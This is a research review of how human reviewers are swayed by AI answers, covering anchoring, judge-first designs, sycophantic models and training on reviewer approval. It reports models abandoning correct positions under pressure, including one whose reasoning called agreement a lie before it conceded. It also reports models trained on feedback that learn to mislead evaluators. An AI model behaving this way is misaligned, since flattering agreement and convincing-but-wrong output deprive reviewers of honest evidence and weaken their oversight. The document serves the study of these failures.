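A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first could adjust too little from it, or could selectively recall evidence that supports it. A teacher who sees a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 might raise it to 6 and stop there, or might notice the clumsy sentences that justify a 5 and overlook the good argument. More effort should help with insufficient adjustment, but it helps with selective recall only if the teacher looks for reasons why the suggestion is wrong. Judging first should protect against both, because the teacher weighs the evidence before seeing the suggested grade.

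An AI's answer usually contains information and often comes with an argument, unlike the random number from a wheel in an anchoring experiment. A reviewer who moves towards the AI's answer may be anchored, persuaded or making good use of a capable adviser, and the final verdict can be the same in all three cases.

### How much weight the AI deserves

Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

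Weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 60 out of 100, sees that an AI gave it 80, and settles on 65. The weight of advice is (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.25. It would be 0 if the teacher ignored the AI and 1 if the teacher adopted its grade.

Whether 0.25 is too much or too little depends on how accurate the teacher and the AI are. Let σ_T and σ_A be the typical size (standard deviation) of their errors. If neither grades too high or too low on average and their errors are unrelated, this weight gives the smallest expected squared error:

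Best weight = σ_T² ÷ (σ_T² + σ_A²)

If the teacher is typically off by 10 points and the AI by 5, the best weight for the AI's grade is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, which gives a grade of 76, so the teacher who settled on 65 relied on the AI far too little. But if the AI is typically off by 20 points, the best weight is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, and 65 is almost exactly right.

Errors are often related, for instance because the same misleading passage fools both graders. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the formula becomes:

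Best weight = (σ_T² − ρσ_Tσ_A) ÷ (σ_T² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Tσ_A)

If the teacher's error is 10 points, the AI's is 5, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's grade is (100 − 25) ÷ (125 − 50) = 1. The teacher should adopt the AI's grade, because averaging in the teacher's own estimate would not make it more accurate.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did. The problem is giving advice a weight that has little to do with its quality. People often give advice too little weight, so a large move towards the AI's answer is not in itself a sign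 of bias.

Researchers can't calculate the weight of advice for a reviewer who saw the AI's answer first, because there is no initial judgement to compare with the final one. Instead, they usually compare groups of people who saw different advice, or the same advice with a different label.

### The same grade with two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one student exercise each. Every exercise came with a deliberately wrong suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others read that an AI grading system had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. An exercise with four correct answers deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and one with a single correct answer deserved a 2,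 so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers were more willing to let a harsh grade stand if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

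Much of the gap was unrelated to the AI label. Whichever label they saw, teachers gave about 6.5 on average to work that deserved an 8 and just under 4 to work that deserved a 2. These averages assume that few teachers graded the better work above 8 or the weaker work below 2. Goulas and colleagues interpret the pattern as strong anchoring on the suggested 5, but no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown. Some teachers may also have had other reasons to depart from the checklist, as a few mentioned making allowances for illness, learning difficulties or a student's family circumstances.

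Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and its perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The teachers rated the grader's ability and responsibility only after choosing their own grade, so the ratings might be justifications for the grade. The explanation also depends on teachers having rated the AI as more able than a human colleague, but the paper reports that they rated it as less able in both scenarios.

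Experience with technology did not seem to protect teachers from the label's effect. The effect on harsh grades was significant among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, those under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees, but not among those less confident with technology, older teachers or those with only a bachelor's degree. The differences between these groups are uncertain.

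The checklist gave these teachers the answer, so they had the knowledge to correct the grade. Reviewers usually have no such checklist, and Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could lead them either to rely more on the AI or to think for themselves.

### Large errors and small ones

A reviewer who lets many small errors through could still be useful by stopping the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people do this when they monitor predictions. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 US high-school students in a national maths test from nine facts about each, such as family background and favourite subject. For each student, they received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The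 recommendation was already filled in, and 184 participants could adjust it, while 108 others had to accept it.

Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 60% of those with the largest errors (at least 26 percentiles) and 64% of the rest. Their changes were also smaller on average for the largest errors, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest. If each change counts as flagging an error, their sensitivity (d′) was about −0.1, so they were no better than chance at telling the worst recommendations from the others.

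The adjustments also made the predictions slightly worse. Final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles when people could adjust them and 17.4 when they could not. Yet people who could make adjustments were more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41). When choosing whose recommendations to use, participants who had to accept them picked the model 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points.

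This is only weak evidence of anchoring, because people working without a recommendation might have made the same mistakes. Participants saw the same nine facts as the model, and its largest errors were probably about students whose results did not match their profiles, such as one who had a strong profile but did badly. Nothing on the screen would have revealed the mismatch. The experiment does show that a reviewer with no more information than the AI may have little chance of catching its worst errors, however willing they are to intervene.

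The source of the recommendation mattered less than it did for the teachers. Participants changed the model's recommendations about as often as the other person's, but their changes to the person's recommendations were almost one percentile larger, even though the two sources gave nearly identical recommendations.

### Doctors who moved partway towards bad advice

Being pulled towards a bad suggestion can lead to a good decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied 228 US critical-care physicians. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each physician decided on four to six difficult cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments, and five specialists had already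 rated every treatment. An AI system gave some physicians a single recommended treatment, others two or three options to consider, and the rest one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without AI.

The AI's recommendations had looked better than doctors' actual decisions in the records of 6,928 patients, but its recommendations for these difficult cases were often poor.

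| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Estimated share if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from having no AI, although the single recommendation came close to significance (p = 0.077). Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to let physicians think more independently.

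When physicians saw a single AI recommendation, they chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Reviewers who were good at telling the two apart would have moved more towards the good ones.

Neighbouring treatments matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and were one step away on the other. Overall, physicians chose them about as often with the recommendation (33.2%) as without AI (33.3%). When the recommendation was good, however, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, presumably because many physicians chose the recommended treatment itself. When it was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. That rise could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was highly significant.

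When the AI's recommendation was poor, treatments close to it were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away. Physicians who went only partway towards the recommendation therefore often made a good choice. In the case of a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and low blood pressure, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to make a vasopressor depend on how she responded to fluid. The AI could not have suggested this, because its options included no conditional plans.

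Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think a surprising recommendation makes doctors reconsider the patient. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. But insufficient adjustment would produce much the same pattern. A doctor who starts from a poor recommendation, sees that something is wrong and changes one part of it will choose a treatment close to the recommended one.

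If the recommendation makes doctors think again, it should help in other cases too, but if it anchors them, it should help only when a good treatment happens to be close to the bad suggestion. The experiment had only six cases, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so the results cannot settle which explanation is right.

### Influence that experts do not mention

Some decisions in expert work, such as which statistical method to use, have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make these decisions themselves when they hand work to an AI agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Anthropic ran the study, and the participants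 worked with its coding agent, Claude Code.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a task in which participants had about an hour to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional agricultural cooperative, and then had to recommend expanding or ending it. Along the way they made four decisions about methods, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the AI agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other option.

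Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. The agent's preference also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four methods alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations. Always guessing the most common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

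Both options were reasonable, so participants did not make a mistake by following the agent. But a coin flip determined the agent's preference, so it contained no information about which method was better. The agent also gave arguments, so participants may have been persuaded more than anchored. Outside the experiment, a model's preferences are not random. If thousands of analysts use the same model, they may all lean towards the same methods, and comparing their results would not reveal this shared preference.

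More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The rest may still have been aware of its influence, since people asked to justify a statistical method will naturally give statistical reasons. Another weakness is procedural, since according to KIberblick the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

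Asking experienced reviewers whether the AI's answer influenced them is a poor way to find out, because professionals can deny being anchored when they were. The Transmitter (2026) describes an experiment, run long before professionals had AI agents, in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience valued homes whose listing prices the researchers had altered. The altered prices influenced the estate agents as much as undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own professional judgement.

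### Judging first

Under a judge-first procedure, reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a problem before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. As a group, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's suggestion straight away with an explanation or a confidence level.

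Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it did not show that judging before seeing the AI's answer works by itself.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the effect of judging before seeing the AI's answer, using an AI that got steadily worse. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the final block, they also paired each sound with a visualisation from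 a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave a verdict and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their verdict.

Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference overall (p = 0.72), and in the final block the group that judged first did worse.

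| | AI first | Judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final block | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Mentioned the AI's decline unprompted | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Reported it when asked about changes | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The AI was wrong about every recording in the final block, so the figures for that block are also the share of AI errors that reviewers caught. The judge-first group accepted almost half of the wrong recommendations, even though they had all just made their own diagnosis.

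The evidence that judging first did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. The two groups' accuracy changed differently across the blocks (p = 0.037). But the AI-first group's 12.5-point lead in the final block, taken alone, could be due to chance, because the standard deviations in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points.

### Why an independent verdict did not protect them

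The judge-first group's initial verdicts did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the group's final answers. On balance, participants made correct diagnoses and then changed them to match the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues think that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. By the third block, the judge-first group had become less confident in their initial verdicts, although those verdicts were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not drop measurably until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy encouraged this self-doubt, but they call this explanation tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

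Giving way would have been sensible if the advertised figure had been true. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree:

AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24

Doctor right, AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

The AI would be right in eight out of nine disagreements. If it were really right only half the time overall, the doctor would be right in three out of four disagreements, and changing the verdict would usually be a mistake.

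The number of disagreements could have revealed the problem. This doctor should expect to disagree with the advertised AI on about 27% of recordings, rising to 50% if the AI is right half the time and 75% if it is always wrong. As Schlicker and colleagues describe the trials, participants never learned the correct diagnosis, so frequent disagreement was one of the few clues they had. But only 6 of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and only 18 reported it when asked about changes.

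When reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, they create a written record of every disagreement, but they may not notice a trend in those disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such trends, because they can monitor many cases at once.

Participants who judge first may also change their verdict too easily because they know they can. The experts who worked with Anthropic's agent often abandoned a side they had already taken, although they had not been required to commit to it beforehand. Already having an opinion does not seem to protect people much from being swayed when a capable system gives a different answer.

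### How far the heart-sound result applies

The paper refers to all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 22 had no professional experience. Experience did not affect the results in this experiment, but only 11 participants were beyond their residency, the supervised years after medical school. More experienced reviewers might therefore still defend their verdicts better.

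Everyone completed the four blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the decline. The stable initial verdicts in the judge-first group are evidence against fatigue as the main cause. The final block is harder to explain because the AI's accuracy fell to zero at the same time as the sounds and images stopped matching, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

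The AI's decline was also unusually steep. A real tool that became slightly less accurate after a change of equipment would produce fewer disagreements, so the problem would be harder to catch. But doctors in a clinic could also see the patient and consult other test results, which might make them more willing to overrule the AI.

Whether judging first counts as a failure also depends on what oversight is meant to achieve. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants with AI missed the first standard when the AI worked well, scoring 81.5% accuracy against the AI's 90%. They missed the second in the later blocks, when their final answers were less accurate than the judge-first group's unaided verdicts.

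One alternative is to keep the initial verdict and send every disagreement to a second reviewer, who does not know which verdict came from the AI. None of these experiments tested this. For the doctor who is right 75% of the time, 27% of cases would go to a second reviewer if the AI were 96% accurate. In another 1% of cases, the doctor and the AI would make the same mistake and nobody would look again. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, shared mistakes would rise to 12.5% of cases, but half of all cases would go to a second reviewer, and that increase would be hard to overlook.

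## What happens to a reviewer's certainty when the AI tends to agree?

People tend to become surer of their views after talking to an AI that agrees with them, even when those views are wrong. But agreement does not always lead to worse decisions. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, an AI that measurably favoured people's first inclinations still improved their answers to questions with a right answer. Most experiments on this subject study advice or opinion in a single short conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about professionals who review work for hours with the same AI.

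Sycophantic drift is the gradual loss of independence between reviewer and AI, as the AI adapts to the reviewer and the reviewer takes its agreement as evidence. Three processes could contribute to it:

- Within a conversation, the model moves towards the view the reviewer has stated. Researchers have measured this repeatedly, though mostly with simulated users.
- After repeated agreement, the reviewer grows surer or lowers their standards. Researchers have measured increases in certainty within single conversations. It is only an inference that certainty builds up over weeks or that standards slip.
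- Developers train models on what reviewers approve, and later models get better at winning approval. Researchers have produced this effect in experiments, but its influence on the faults in current models is mostly inferred.

### What agreement is worth

An AI's agreement is evidence only if the AI agrees with right claims more often than with wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that a claim is right and asks an AI, which agrees. By Bayes' rule, the confidence this justifies is:

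P(right | agrees) = 0.6 × P(agrees | right) ÷ [0.6 × P(agrees | right) + 0.4 × P(agrees | wrong)]

Suppose 60% of a reviewer's claims are right. If the AI is an independent checker that agrees with 90% of right claims and 30% of wrong ones, the probability that a claim it agrees with is right is 0.54 ÷ 0.66, or 82%. If the AI is a sycophantic model that agrees with 95% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones, the probability is 0.57 ÷ 0.93, or 61%.

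| | Independent checker | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence if it agrees | 82% | 61% |
| Justified confidence if it disagrees | 18% | 43% |
| How often it disagrees | 34% | 7% |

The sycophantic model's agreement should barely move the reviewer. Its disagreement is worth more, but the reviewer will seldom see it.

Repeated agreement makes the error larger. The reviewer starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 that the claim is right, and each agreement from an independent checker multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. After three agreements the odds are 40.5 to 1, or 98%. Each agreement from the sycophantic model multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, so after three agreements they are about 1.76 to 1, or 64%. A reviewer who treats the sycophantic model's three agreements as independent checks is therefore overconfident by 34 percentage points.

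Even 64% is a high estimate, because it depends on the three agreements being separate pieces of evidence. If the reviewer asks the same model three times in one conversation, its second and third answers may repeat the first, in which case the right figure is still 61%.

### How long models hold a correct position

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up a correct position under sustained pressure. One language model played a mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions rested on a false factual premise and half on a stereotype. The researchers counted the tested model as having given up its position only when it asserted the premise as a general truth in its own voice.

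| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to state the correct position in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of a sample.

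The models often gave in even when their reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and held that position for several turns, but gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it replies, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply. When Tang and colleagues could read the trace from the turn where a model gave in, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and type of question.

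Real reviewers probably argue less than the user in the SPINE conversations. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark that scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy, describes those conversations as near-continuous cross-examination. The style of pressure matters too. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted 20% of the false premises within five turns instead of 50%.

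A reviewer who argues with the model until it agrees may give that agreement too much weight. When a person objects and then concedes, the evidence seems to have persuaded them, so a model's late agreement could seem more convincing than an immediate yes. But a model that tends to agree may have conceded only because the reviewer kept arguing.

Instructions can make a model less likely to give in to a user's wrong answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions where a simulated user kept supporting a wrong answer. Its final accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when they told it to put agreement first. On ordinary test questions without pressure, all versions scored between 53% and 55%.

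### How agreement raises certainty

An AI can make people too sure of themselves without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a reasoner who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule but is wrong about where the evidence comes from. The reasoner starts with some data d₀, favours a hypothesis h* and tells the AI. An unbiased AI then picks examples from the world as it is, and over many examples the reasoner moves towards the truth. A sycophantic AI picks examples that would be likely if h* were true. Averaged over all the hypotheses the reasoner might have named and all the examples the AI might have given, nothing changes:

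average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here d₁ is the AI's example and h is any hypothesis. As a group, such reasoners get no closer to the truth, but each becomes more certain of the hypothesis they started with.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, using a puzzle from 1960 in which players must discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, an AI showed them a new sequence that fitted the true rule.

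| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed model was about as bad as the one instructed to confirm. A fifth group used an AI that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that flattery did extra harm. The experiment has weaknesses. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, and 16.1% of the random-sequence group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

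This could easily happen in review. Suppose a programmer believes a function is correct and asks an AI for test cases. If the AI suggests only cases that fit the programmer's understanding of the function, every test will pass, but none will have had much chance of failing.

Experiments on political opinion also point to the selection of evidence. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that validated people's views with chatbots that challenged them, in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, or pets in the control group (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The later experiments added other topics and models.

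Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a validating chatbot raised users' certainty by about 4 percentage points and made their attitudes about 2.7 points more extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. In the third experiment, one-sided facts drove the changes in attitude, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The topics discussed have no agreed right answer, so the increase in certainty is not evidence of overconfidence.

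Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used an online community's judgments as a rough standard of correctness. They asked 1,605 people to imagine being the person the community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Participants who read a reply that took their side felt 62% more "in the right" in one experiment, and 43% more in another, than those who read a reply that agreed with the community. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns, and the difference was 25%. It made no difference whether the reply was warm or neutral, or whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

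None of these comparisons included a group that received no advice, so the gap could come partly from critical replies that lowered people's certainty, as well as from sycophantic ones that raised it.

### Agreement that also informs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group, and their results are more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, which made it sycophantic by the researchers' measure.

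The AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas they should have ended up further apart if sycophancy entrenches people. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so part of the accompanying rise in confidence was probably justified. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but still did not push them further apart than having no AI.

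The likely reason is that even a biased adviser passes on useful facts. People's views moved closer together when the AI voiced a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people also expect some flattery and discount it, as an employer discounts a glowing reference. In terms of the Bayesian example, these participants may have known roughly how little evidence the AI's agreement provided. But the theory is not settled. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even an ideal Bayesian reasoner grows more and more certain of a false belief when talking with a sycophantic AI.

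In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novice students try to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and the other with one that corrected them. Students achieved 5% of the possible improvement on average with the validating chatbot and 49% with the corrective one. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally. When asked to compare the two, 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy, and students overall rated both about equally helpful and reliable.

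These results are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's because their AI gave people general information about a decision, whereas the validating chatbot supported the specific mistake that kept the students from a solution. In both experiments, people who used AI often seemed less susceptible. Among the students, frequent users' beliefs lost less accuracy, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's larger experiment, frequent users moved further from their first inclination.

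### Do reviewers' standards drift?

A reviewer whose standards slip over time would rate the same work higher on a second review. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested for this by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, though nobody told them it would return.

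The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale of 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed. The study gives better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. A single researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same.

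The study does not show that AI agreement caused any drift, because no AI discussed the ideas with participants or endorsed their ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may have become familiar with the rating scales, compared the published idea with the AI's weaker ones, or changed their minds after reading and reflection. Without a group that saw no AI-generated ideas, the study cannot separate these explanations.

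*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a longitudinal study. People who talked to sycophantic or biased models asked AI more often for judgements and decisions on personal questions. That suggests they grew more dependent on AI, but the prompts do not show whether they became more certain or less accurate.

Applying these findings to professional review takes some guesswork. Naveed and Fain call for studies of longer interactions and harder tasks, since participants in their opinion experiment exchanged only three or four messages per topic. Professionals may know the subject better than those participants and may have to answer for mistakes, which should make agreement less persuasive. But they also hear the same model agree hundreds of times and may never learn which of their verdicts were wrong. Scrutiny can also decline through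 habituation, even when the AI never comments on the reviewer's verdicts, so an experiment to isolate the effect of agreement would need a comparison group whose AI was equally accurate but was not shown the reviewer's opinion.

### Training on what reviewers approve

Reviewers' errors can also shape the next model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answers people preferred, and that people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training a model on such choices rewards it for agreeing with users.

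In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed the effect on error detection. They trained models on human feedback and gave people a few minutes to judge each output. The models became more convincing without becoming more correct. After training, the share of faulty outputs that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 points for programs.

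The clearest case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI traced the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because it is the company's own diagnosis of a complicated update.

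User ratings do not seem to reward more and more sycophancy. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version instructed to put accuracy first scored lowest on respect and satisfaction, but the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Ratings may therefore discourage developers from making models blunter but not encourage them to add more flattery.

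The greater danger for reviewers may be the kind of mistakes that survive training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that if developers optimise research agents for human approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. Whether the effect is harmful depends on what happens to the mistakes that reviewers used to catch.

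Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 15 have obvious faults and 5 have subtle ones. A reviewer catches 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones, and never rejects good work. The developer then trains the model on the reviewer's verdicts, and ten of the obvious faults disappear. Either the model now gets those ten outputs right, or it still gets them wrong in a subtler way.

| | Outputs approved | Faults caught | Faulty outputs approved |
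|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 |
| Ten obvious faults fixed | 95 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 |
| Ten obvious faults made subtle | 93 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 13 |

Approval rises by a similar amount in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell which one has happened. The catch rate also falls in both cases, although fewer faulty outputs get through if the model has really improved. Wen and colleagues could tell the cases apart because they knew the correct answers, which a developer does not have if the reviewer's verdict is the only measure of correctness.

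### Would a contradicting AI help?

An AI that contradicts people indiscriminately is no more informative than one that always agrees. Suppose a model disagrees with 90% of right claims and 95% of wrong ones. A reviewer who was 60% sure of a claim should drop only to 59% when the model disagrees. A reviewer who mistook the model for the independent checker in the earlier example would drop to 18% and probably abandon a claim that is more likely right than wrong.

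In the number puzzle, contradiction seems to have had both good and bad effects. The random sequences often contradicted people's guesses, and confidence fell by 56.8 points on average. Since the scale stops at 100, final confidence in that group averaged at most about 43. 29.5% of participants had the right rule, so the group was overconfident by at most 14 points.

But contradiction also seems to have made people less confident as they reached the right answer. When the AI chose sequences to contradict participants' guesses, confidence fell by 15.8 points among those who never found the rule and by 20.6 points in the whole group. These averages imply that the 14 or so who did find it lost roughly 50 points, though this is a rough estimate for very few people.

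The corrective chatbot that Bo and colleagues built did better, improving students' wrong beliefs without significantly changing their confidence in the right ones, which is what a reviewer would want from a second opinion. However, another model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. An ordinary AI has to identify wrong verdicts without that help. In the heart-sound experiment, many participants gave up correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them.

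Naveed and Fain's results fit either interpretation. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary model. But questions such as whether to adopt a four-day week have no established correct answer, so we can't tell whether the loss of confidence was justified.

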